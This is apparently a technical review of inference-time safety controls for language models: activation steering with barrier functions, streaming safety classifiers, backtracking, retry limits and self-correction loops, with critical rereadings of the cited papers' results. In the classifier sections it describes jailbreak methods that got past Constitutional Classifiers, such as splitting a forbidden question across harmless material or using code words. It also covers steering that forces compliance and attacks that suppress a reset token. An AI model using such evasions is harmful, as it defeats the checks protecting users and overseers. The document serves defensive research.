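The results against static attacks are excellent, but those against adaptive attacks vary widely. Gemma's 53% attack success rate is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 23 points, so it is weak evidence of any protection. It is also the lowest rate among the seven steering strengths that Tran and colleagues tried on Gemma. At the other six, the adaptive attack succeeded 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 70% for the undefended model.

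The paper gives a strength setting of α = 0.01 for the main comparison, but its detailed results show that the table's figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma and 61% on Ministral. A developer who copied the stated setting would get much less protection than the table suggests.

As with InferenceGuard, the scores are not independent of the control. The same classifier labelled the training responses and scored the test responses, so the test won't detect any kind of harm that the classifier consistently misses.

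On one model, Llama-2-7B, simply prompting the model with reminders to be responsible cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2%, the same as BarrierSteer. But with the reminders, the model refused 68% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer and 42% with no control.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether the gain came only from detecting unsafe states. On Gemma, they used the learned barrier as a trigger but applied the same correction whatever the state. Static attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time when the correction added a fixed vector and 12.5% when it removed a fixed direction, compared with 0% for the full method. This suggests that fitting the correction to the current state accounts for much of the gain.

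### The price of stronger steering

For three of the models, scores on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) stayed within about two points of the original, so the paper's claim that performance on ordinary tasks is preserved is fair for them. It does not hold for Qwen2-1.5B, whose mathematics score fell by almost half, from 24.9% to 13.0%. The next table shows how steering strength affects that model.

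| Strength α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 62% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 56% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% | 7% |

Most of the drop in the mathematics score occurs at the weakest setting. The score stays at about 13% up to α = 0.01, then declines gradually to 7% at α = 1. The polytope and both fixed-direction methods also scored 12% to 13%, so the initial loss may come from something the experiments shared, such as how the software ran the modified model, rather than from the barriers. Whatever the cause, the results don't show that this model keeps its mathematical ability.

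The other columns show a clearer trade-off. At α = 1 the adaptive attack almost never works, but the model refuses three in four harmless requests. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 68% and cut the mathematics score from 63% to 10%, with large differences between runs. A developer would have to tune α separately for each model, and a small misjudgement could make the model nearly useless.

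The trade-off also affects the evidence that combining barriers reduces harmful responses. In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 risk categories on Qwen2-1.5B and tested them on 1,120 new prompts covering all the categories. The unmodified model gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time. A single barrier cut this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 cut it to 0.9%.

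These figures support building a safe region out of separate rules less strongly than they appear to, because the barrier trained only on copyright reduced harmful responses across all 14 categories to 5.7%, so it evidently affected much more than copyright. The experiment also used α = 1, and it did not report how often the model refused harmless requests or how well it scored on ordinary tasks.

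The merged function used κ = 0.01, which makes it extremely strict. With 14 barriers, B can be as much as ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, below the smallest barrier value. If all 14 had a value of 1, B would be about −263, even though every barrier classifies the state as safe. Once any barrier triggers a correction, the merged function may therefore make it very large. With κ between 2 and 50, where B follows the smallest value more closely, harmful responses rose to 7.6–9.0%, a higher rate than with the average single barrier.

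Enforcing all 14 conditions separately gave 1.8%. Combining barriers therefore seems to help, but the further improvement to 0.9% may only reflect stronger steering. Counting refusals of harmless requests could settle this.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A barrier function lets the state get arbitrarily close to the boundary, provided it slows down as it approaches. In the worked example, the first coordinate can go from 0.9 to 0.95 to 0.975, and eventually a tiny error in the classifier or the arithmetic would be enough to put the state outside the safe region. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that keeps the state a minimum distance from the boundary.

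Let d be the clearance, meaning the toxicity threshold minus the current toxicity score. The developer chooses a margin ε that d must never fall below and a larger target d_c. The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as d approaches the margin:

V(d) = ln(d/(d − ε)).

It then requires the penalty to move towards its value at the target:

dV/dt ≤ −β × (V(d) − V(d_c)),

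where β sets the speed. When d is below the target, this forces the clearance to grow. When d is above it, the clearance may shrink, but only at a limited rate.

With ε = 0.1, d_c = 0.3 and β = 2, a state with clearance d = 0.2 must move away from the threshold at a rate of at least 0.115. The ordinary barrier condition with α = 0.5 would let the same state approach the threshold at a rate of up to 0.1. Singh and colleagues prove that d never falls below the smaller of its starting value and d_c, provided that the state starts with more clearance than ε and, if it starts below the target, is already moving away from the threshold fast enough.

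The margin can also compensate for some classifier error. If the filter uses a smooth approximation that is always within 0.03 of the real toxicity score, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves a margin of at least 0.07 on the real score.

The proof concerns an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which depth varies continuously, like time, instead of being divided into layers. The controller adjusts the first token, but the toxicity score depends on the last one, so the adjustment affects the clearance only indirectly, by changing how fast it grows or shrinks. An accelerator pedal similarly changes a car's position by first changing its speed. The proof also assumes that the adjustment can be as large as necessary and that tokens are not sampled randomly. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this model and its toxicity score,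 not to the behaviour of a deployed language model.

Singh and colleagues simulated two tokens moving on a circle. In 150 undisturbed trials, neither the ordinary barrier filter nor the new one let the state cross the toxicity threshold. The median closest approach was 0.08 with the ordinary filter and 0.34 with the new one. But the new filter broke its own margin in two of the 150 trials (1.3%). Singh and colleagues consider it plausible that this happened because the simulation corrects at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous correction, but they did not test shorter intervals.

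They then added disturbances to the control signal. At a disturbance size of 0.10, the state crossed the threshold in 55% of trials with the ordinary filter and 18% with the new one. At 0.20, the figures were 78% and 65%. The new filter also needed about 56 times as much control effort in the undisturbed trials. Large corrections do no harm in this toy system, but in a real language model they could easily damage the text, as they did when Tran and colleagues raised α.

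### Feedback from layer to layer

Control theory can also be used to move a model's internal state to a target, rather than keep it inside a region. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) do this by adapting the PID controller, which is standard in industry. The network's layers serve as the controller's time steps, so it makes a series of corrections from one layer to the next while the model processes a token.

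The error at layer k is the difference between two averages: the mean activation on prompts that show the desired behaviour, and the mean on prompts that don't. Call it e(k). The controller adds up three terms:

u(k) = K_p × e(k) + K_i × (sum of errors so far) + K_d × (change in the error since the last layer).

The first, proportional term responds to the current error. Nguyen and colleagues show that popular steering methods, including adding a fixed vector at each layer, use only this term, and that it leaves a lasting error if something keeps pushing the state away. Suppose the correction at each layer removes half of the error, but the layer then adds 0.1. The error settles at 0.2, where each correction removes the same 0.1 that the layer adds.

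The integral term removes this remainder. It grows as long as any error persists, until it supplies the missing 0.1 by itself. It also tends to overshoot, because the accumulated errors keep pushing the state after it has reached the target. The derivative term reduces the overshoot by counteracting rapid changes. Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern in an untrained 150-layer network and in Qwen2.5-3B. Proportional control alone settled at a nonzero error, adding the integral term brought the error close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller.

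They report that the full controller outperformed existing steering methods on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on image generators. Because the errors are averages over sets of prompts, the controller corrects the typical drift between layers but doesn't check whether a particular response is going wrong. It also sets no boundary. In one of the paper's tasks, the controller makes models comply with harmful requests by using the activations for harmless prompts as the target, so its stability helps the attacker.

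### From a safe state to safe text

Tran and colleagues prove that each BarrierSteer correction meets the barrier condition for the merged function B. Under their assumptions, a state inside the learned region stays inside. For a state outside, each correction shrinks the violation to at most e^(−α) of its previous size. They assume that the barriers are smooth and that the difference between two neighbouring tokens' hidden states describes local changes in the state well. The second assumption is questionable because the model computes a fresh state for every token, and neighbouring states need not be close.

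The theorem also guarantees little at practical settings. At α = 0.1, it guarantees that a violation shrinks by about 10% per token, so halving it could take seven tokens. At α = 0.001, the guaranteed reduction is 0.1% per token, which can't account for the large effect measured at that setting, where the success rate of static attacks on Qwen2-1.5B fell from 23.9% to 0.2%.

A more likely explanation is that BarrierSteer builds the corrected state from the previous one. In the worked example, as α approaches zero, the corrected step approaches (0, 0.1), so the software keeps the sideways part of the move and cancels nearly all of the part towards the wall. If the previous state was safe, this is often enough to keep the new one safe, whatever the value of α.

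Even a state well inside the region can produce harmful text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the correction and the sampling of tokens can still lead to unsafe output. They also accept that no finite set of examples can make the learned region match harmfulness for every possible response. They claim no worst-case guarantee for the text, and only tests can show whether the boundary matches harm.

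A correction can also be too small to change what the model writes. In the final layer, the score of each token i is roughly w_i·h, where h is the internal state and w_i is a fixed list of numbers for that token. If token A leads token B by a margin m, moving h by less than m/‖w_A − w_B‖ cannot put B ahead. For example, if the margin is 4 and the distance between w_A and w_B is 2, h has to move by at least 2.

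This length measures how robust the model's choice is to small disturbances, not whether the choice is safe. If the dose field should contain 5 but the model strongly prefers "50", the wrong entry is very robust. At temperature 0, a correction of length 1 in the final layer could move the state across a learned boundary into the safe region without changing the entry from 50.

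## Checking text during generation, then stopping, rewinding or resampling

Checking the text as the model writes it is a more direct control than correcting a hidden state, because the correction doesn't determine what the model writes next. The checker is usually a separate classifier, though it can also be a function of the hidden states, like the ones used for steering.

After every token, or every few tokens, the checker scores the text so far. If the score crosses a threshold, the software can stop and show a refusal. It can also rewind, deleting the text back to an earlier point and letting the model continue from there, or discard the draft and start again. Stopping leaves the user without an answer. Rewinding and restarting usually produce one, but each new attempt is another chance for unsafe text to pass the checker.

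### Judging an unfinished text

A checker that scores a reply as it streams has to judge the opening words before the rest arrives. For example, a reply about missed medicine might begin "You can take a double dose" and continue with either "if your doctor has told you to" or "whenever you forget". A checker that runs on the finished reply can distinguish the two, but by the time a streaming checker receives the ending, the user may have already read the opening.

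Training labels make this harder because, as with BarrierSteer, they usually apply to a whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker trained for the AI company Anthropic to predict at every token whether the complete reply would be harmful. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), addresses a weakness of such training. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening to 0.5. That score would be right for reweighting tokens, which requires the chance of a harmful ending, but a control that cuts off the reply needs a score for whether harm has already appeared.

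Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the tokens unequal weight in training. If z_t is the checker's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of token t is

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ),

where τ was 1 in their experiments. If a harmful exchange had just two positions, an opening with a score of −4 and a harmful passage with a score of 4, the opening would get 0.03% of the weight. The checker can then call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training punishes it heavily.

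The averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping a reply, which matters because a streaming checker has so many chances to be wrong. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, and one flag were enough to stop the reply, the software would cut off 9.5% of replies of 1,000 tokens.

A lower threshold raises the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. Developers often choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first, then accept the resulting miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The software can also hold back some text until the checker has seen what follows, which improves accuracy but makes the user wait.

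Early detection can work well on average. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a monitor on 29,000 prompts and replies with approximate labels for individual tokens. The monitor reached at least 95% of the performance of checkers that read the full text, after seeing an average of 18% of each reply. In a 500-token reply, 18% is 90 tokens, which is enough to contain a password or a wrong dose.

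### Stopping the stream

The "constitution" of a Constitutional Classifier is a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content, here about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule. Other steps translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, and the classifiers train on the results. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the reply as it is generated and stops it when the score for forbidden content gets too high.

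Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of the attempts in their 113 reports got the guarded prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a usable product.

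A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. The human attackers never tested this version, so the best evidence of robustness comes from a different system than the best evidence of small increases in refusals and running cost.

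Most of the protection seems to have come from the input classifier, which reads the prompt. On a sample of the attackers' own queries, the safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had triggered correctly, but a fault in the surrounding software continued to send the user up to 128 tokens of text. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

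### Cheaper checks that read both sides

Attackers later found two ways past the original design. They scattered a forbidden question across harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and told the model to reassemble it. They also had the model use code words, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Such tricks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly without them, and 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues take the wide gap between those two scores as a sign that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

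An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. This takes more compute, so a lighter check runs first. In the final design, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's hidden states, scores every exchange. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the hidden states. If the score is high, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the software combines the two scores. The probe can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals, because a high score only triggers the second check. It sent on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so roughly one escalated exchange in a hundred ended in a refusal. However, the second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, because they are never sent to it.

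The next table compares the designs. A serious break is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious breaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
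| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well supported, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. With one break in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the oldest design's rate of 0.019. The designs also guarded different models, and the target questions and rewards changed. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The paid attackers found none for the design in the third row either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

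The paper's comparison of refusal rates is also less favourable than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design, but their own rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%. Two of the newer designs also refused less than the final one.

### What current products do after an alarm

A system that stops a response can pass the request to another model instead of refusing. When a biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 raises an alarm, the software sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. According to Anthropic's figures in Mint's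 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, a later model, Fable 5.2, makes about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than its predecessor.

These figures are relative, so a cut of 85% could take fallbacks from 20% of questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. They also don't show how many harmful requests the looser classifier now misses. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

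OpenAI uses classifiers on GPT-6 Astra to guard against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may be prompted to review the action. If the task is running through the programming interface, it stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity, but gives no miss or false alarm rate for the classifiers. Its most prominent safeguard figure, that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, measures the model's trained refusals rather than the classifiers.

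OpenAI tightened the default limits again for the newer GPT-6.2 models. It accepts that this blocks some legitimate research on software flaws, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from this how the companies balance misses against false alarms. The 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers is much more informative than the launch announcements.

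### Training a model to start again

A model can also learn to flag its own unsafe output. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces it, the software hides the preceding draft from the user, and the model writes a new reply. The rejected draft stays in the model's context, where it may help the model avoid the same mistake.

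In the first of two training stages, the model saw the beginnings of unsafe replies, each followed by the reset token and a safe reply. In the second, it learned from pairs of replies in which the preferred one reset after an unsafe beginning or continued without resetting after a safe one. The first stage alone had little effect because the models hardly ever reset. After both stages, 1.5% of Llama-3-8B's replies to 1,033 risky prompts were unsafe, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the share was 6.1%, compared with 10.8%. As with BarrierSteer, the same classifier (here Llama Guard 2) selected the training examples and judged the results.

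Llama reset on about half of these prompts, far more often than the ordinary version wrote anything unsafe, so many of the resets must have been false alarms. Resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level, while lowering it a lot doubled the rate of unsafe replies. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

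The results against deliberate attacks were mixed. One attack, which starts the model's reply with words such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", succeeded 85% of the time on the ordinary Llama and 2.6% of the time on the version that could reset. An attack designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 73% on the ordinary model. AutoDAN, which evolves long and fluent jailbreak prompts, still succeeded 37% of the time on the version that could reset.

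Llama reset in 84.5% of its replies to AutoDAN, and 37% of its replies were unsafe. These figures add up to 121.5%, so if both cover the same replies, Llama must have reset and then written an unsafe second attempt in at least 21.5% of them. Zhang and colleagues mention in passing that a provider could return a fixed refusal after any reset, which would have prevented these unsafe replies.

Throwing away a whole draft is also wasteful when only one sentence is bad. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that the model may already have written pages, and trains models to go back to any point and replace only the faulty part. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the kind of violation and then the number of tokens to delete, so it doesn't have to repeat the faulty passage. The paper also reports that training on data made by the earlier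 method left a model much worse at ordinary requests.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Any system that retries until the checker is satisfied has a weakness that a little algebra brings out. Let p be the chance that a draft is unsafe, m the checker's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. A draft is unsafe and passes with probability pm. It is safe and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). If the software keeps drawing new drafts until one passes, the unsafe share of what it releases is

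pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

On ordinary prompts, where 5% of drafts are unsafe, a checker with m = 10% and f = 2% reduces the unsafe share of released replies from 5% to 0.53% (0.005/0.936). If an attacker finds a prompt that makes 90% of drafts unsafe, the share rises to 48% (0.09/0.188). If the software blocked the reply after one failed draft instead of resampling, it would release unsafe text in only 9% of cases.

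The checker is equally accurate in both situations, but under attack it rejects most drafts, and each rejection leads to another draft that it might wrongly accept. The table shows the effect of limiting the number of drafts.

| Drafts allowed | Ordinary: unsafe text released | Ordinary: no answer | Attack: unsafe text released | Attack: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 6.4% | 9% | 81% |
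| 2 | 0.53% | 0.4% | 16% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.53% | 0.03% | 22% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.53% | 0% | 42% | 12% |
| No limit | 0.53% | 0% | 48% | 0% |

Ordinary users get nearly all the benefit from the second draft, and further retries mainly help the attacker. A better checker would help, but without a limit on retries it would have to miss no more than about one in 900 unsafe drafts to keep the unsafe share below 1% under this attack.

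Repeated alarms are also evidence that the prompt is an attack. If one prompt in a hundred is an attack of this kind, a single alarm raises the probability of an attack to 11%, two in a row raise it to 62%, and three raise it to 95%. The software should therefore cap retries at one or two and treat repeated alarms as a reason to refuse. The same applies to an AI agent whose action has been blocked. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model fails merely for trying a command similar to one that an automated reviewer has just rejected.

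The formula assumes independent draws, with every draft equally likely to be unsafe and the checker making errors at random. Real prompts differ in risk, as the backtracking experiments show. At temperature 1, the ordinary Llama model wrote an unsafe reply 14.4% of the time. If every prompt carried that risk, ten draws would include at least one unsafe reply for 79% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues found 66%, so the unsafe replies must have clustered on certain prompts. The value of p should therefore be specific to the prompt in question, because an average over all traffic understates the risk of dangerous prompts.

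The checker's misses also tend to cluster on particular prompts. If it missed every unsafe draft on one prompt in ten and none on the others, the unsafe share under attack would be about 9% with or without retries, because new drafts wouldn't change its verdict. At temperature 0, a retry may only reproduce the same draft. A real system probably falls somewhere between these cases and the 48%, and its developer can find out where by recording how often an unsafe draft passes after the checker has rejected earlier ones.

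### Rewinding claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a reply one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence. A claim ends when it has reached a minimum length and the model gives a full stop or a line break a high enough probability. A separate safety classifier, called a guardrail, then scores the text so far for "safe" and for each kind of harm. If the "safe" score exceeds the highest harm score by more than a margin α_b, the model continues. Otherwise the software deletes the claim and the model writes another. For example, if the "safe" score is 0.7 and the highest harm score is 0.2, for violence, a margin of 0.4 would keep the claim and a margin of 0.6 would delete it.

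If the model gets stuck, the software adds random noise to the model's stored internal calculations to make the next attempt more varied. The published algorithm has no step for stopping and returning a refusal.

Rewinding is much faster than writing complete replies and choosing among them. In tests with Llama 3.1 models, picking the safest of ten replies took over 40 seconds per prompt, while rewinding took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the guardrail stored its work on earlier claims. The guardrail also gave the rewound replies lower risk scores.

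Kang and colleagues claim to prove that rewinding leaves the model's preferences among safe replies intact, so that the output follows the true conditional distribution. The proof appears to be wrong. Let u be the probability that the guardrail rejects the next claim, and v the probability of one particular acceptable claim. The model may write that claim at the first attempt, after one rejection, after two, and so on, which gives a total of

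v + uv + u²v + … = v/(1 − u).

The published proof multiplies each term by an extra 1 − u, so its total is v instead of the correct v/(1 − u). The software therefore divides by the share of claims that pass at each step, 1 − u, which distorts the output in the same way as a token mask.

For safety, this distortion can be worse than the one that masking causes in a format. Suppose a model opens with "Of course, here's how" 90% of the time, and its next sentence is then unsafe 99% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it opens with "Please ask your pharmacist" and continues safely. Both openings are harmless, so the guardrail accepts them. Each rewind returns to the point just after the opening, where p is 99%. With the error rates used above, the software releases unsafe text 82% of the time. Starting again from the beginning would lower this to 45%, because the model would sometimes choose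 the better opening, and stopping at the first alarm would lower it to 9%. A system that rewinds should go further back after a second alarm and refuse after a third.

### What the C-SafeGen certificate covers

Kang and colleagues also offer a certificate, a number that the average risk should not exceed. They define the risk of a reply as 1 minus the guardrail's score for "safe". The developer runs the whole system on N calibration prompts and computes the average risk, R. Because N is finite, the true average could be higher. For a chosen error probability δ, one of their two upper bounds is the value b above R that solves

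R ln(R/b) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N.

The other comes from the binomial distribution, and the certificate uses whichever is smaller. With an average risk of 2% and δ = 5%, the certified risk is about 3.8% for 500 prompts and about 2.5% for 5,000. A developer can also test several settings and keep those that stay below a target, but must then divide δ among all the settings tested, which gives ten settings 0.5% each. In the experiments, every setting that met a target of 10% also stayed below it on the test prompts.

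The theorem is worded as if the limit held for each reply, but the proof covers only the average across replies. An average risk of 2% could mean 98 harmless replies and two that the guardrail rates as certain to be harmful.

A more serious limitation, which InferenceGuard shares, is that the guardrail defines the risk it is meant to control. If a guardrail has only two verdicts and their scores add up to 1, a margin of 0.8 means that every accepted text scores above 0.9 for "safe". If the software checks each finished reply this way, the measured risk is automatically below 10%, even without calibration. In the earlier example of an attack with unlimited retries, 48% of the released text was unsafe, yet all of it had passed the checker and would count as low-risk by this measure. The certificate would mean much more if the calibration replies had independent human labels, because the same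 mathematics would then limit harm as people judge it.

Even with perfect labels, the calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. The two sets must be exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled all the prompts together and picked the calibration set at random. Kang and colleagues included harmful requests with attack strings attached, so their certificate can cover attacks of that kind if they occur in similar proportions. They acknowledge that new kinds of request or attack may invalidate it. Recalibrating on recent traffic can deal with gradual changes in what users ask, but not with an attacker who studies the system and picks prompts on which it fails.

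## Asking the model to correct itself

A separate checker requires training data and extra computing power, and for many bounds nobody has built one. A simpler option is to show the model its own draft and ask it to fix any mistakes. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model does it without outside feedback such as test results, error messages or human comments. It requires no access to token probabilities or hidden states, so a developer can use it with any commercial model.

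### The loop and its settings

The usual loop has four steps:

1. Draft: the model answers the request.
2. Critique: the software sends back the request and the draft, and asks the model what is wrong.
3. Revise: the model writes a new version using the critique.
4. Stop, or return to step 2 with the new version.

Many systems merge the critique and the revision into one request, such as "check your answer and correct any errors".

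The developer chooses whether the model checks only the final answer or the full reasoning, and whether to present the draft as the model's own work or someone else's. The developer also sets the number of rounds, usually between one and five, and a stopping rule. Stopping as soon as the model finds no errors protects good drafts from needless rewriting, but leaves any errors the model missed.

### Early gains and a hidden answer key

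Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) made the loop popular. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, put its average gain at 20% across tasks, with only modest improvements in mathematics. The largest gains came on open-ended tasks such as dialogue, where people or another model picked the version they preferred. A revision can be preferred without being correct or better than the original.

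Huang and colleagues (2023) then tested the loop on reasoning problems and found that it often made answers worse. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, re-examines one of their results. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems at first, but only 183 after one round of self-correction. The revision could have fixed at most the nine answers that were wrong at the start, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones.

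In another of their tests, the software used the answer key to select only the wrong answers for GPT-4 to revise. GPT-4 corrected four of the nine, which raised the score to 195. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had also relied on correct answers in this way. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), a review by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) concluded that the field often overstated the method's success because of impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons.

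An answer key can make even random guessing look like self-correction. A program that guesses on five-option questions gets 20% right. If the software makes it guess again up to ten times whenever it is wrong, its score rises to 91% by chance alone.

### Repairs and breaks

Whether a loop helps depends on two numbers. The repair rate, r, is the share of bad outputs that one round makes good, and the break rate, b, is the share of good outputs that one round makes bad. If A_t is the share of good outputs after round t, the next round keeps 1 − b of the good ones and adds r of the bad ones:

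A_(t+1) = (1 − b)·A_t + r·(1 − A_t).

The share stops changing when breaks and repairs balance, so that b·A = r·(1 − A). Solving for A gives the limit

A* = r/(r + b).

Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − r − b. After t rounds,

A_t = A* + (1 − r − b)^t × (A_0 − A*).

The last term shrinks to zero unless both rates are 0 or both are 1, so the loop's final accuracy does not depend on how good the first drafts were.

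Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result in other terms. Their confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer stays right, or 1 − b. Their critique score, CS, is the repair rate. The limit becomes CS/(1 − CL + CS). They measured both quantities in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight sets of tasks. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed about the same.

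A round raises accuracy only if it repairs more outputs than it breaks, which means

r/b > A/(1 − A).

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) proposes running another round only if the share of bad outputs it repairs, divided by the share of good outputs it spoils, exceeds the ratio of good outputs to bad. That threshold is 3 when 75% of outputs are good and 19 when 95% are, so a loop with the same two rates can improve a weak model and harm a strong one. When 95% of outputs are already good, a round that spoils more than 1/19 of them, or 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if it repairs every bad output.

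Stav and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the rates. They tested five models at temperature 0, with one round of revision. In one task, SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The other tasks in the table are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and task | Right at first | Repair rate | Break rate | Right after one round | Limit |
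|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0.74 | 0 | 93.6% | 100% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 65.0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 34.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 13.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 85.1% | 88% |

The last column is extrapolated from the single round that Stav and colleagues ran. The measured break rate of zero is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a set of 234 puzzles, of which Haiku initially solved 177. With no breaks among those 177 right answers, the true break rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, which would lower the limit from 100% to 98%.

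A steady score can be misleading. Haiku's accuracy on BBEH barely moved, but 13% of all answers went from wrong to right and another 13% from right to wrong. On HLE, it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second attempt was unlikely to repeat. Stav and colleagues report these changes as a share of all questions, 8.5%, which makes the loss seem much milder.

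### When the rates change from round to round

The formula assumes that r and b stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues justify this for a single question by giving the model only its latest answer, so the round number can't affect its output. But questions differ in difficulty. If half the wrong answers are easy to repair and the rest are impossible, the repair rate may be 0.5 in the first round and 0 in every later one. If no correct answers were broken, the formula would predict that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, but the actual loop would never fix half the errors.

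*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that this happens with some models. Li collected wrong solutions to school maths problems and let each model try to correct its own. DeepSeek's chat model repaired 17% in one attempt and 20% over three rounds. If it had kept repairing the remaining solutions at the same rate, without undoing any repairs, it would have reached 42%. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the same calculation predicts (68% against 61%) and Claude 3 Haiku slightly worse (61% against 64%). The comparison is rough because Li used a different procedure for the repeated rounds and counted the best result.

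A stopping rule changes the rates too. Suppose the software asks for a revision only when the critique reports an error. Let m be the critique's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. If rewriting a bad draft succeeds with probability g, and rewriting a good one spoils it with probability h, then

r = (1 − m)·g and b = f·h.

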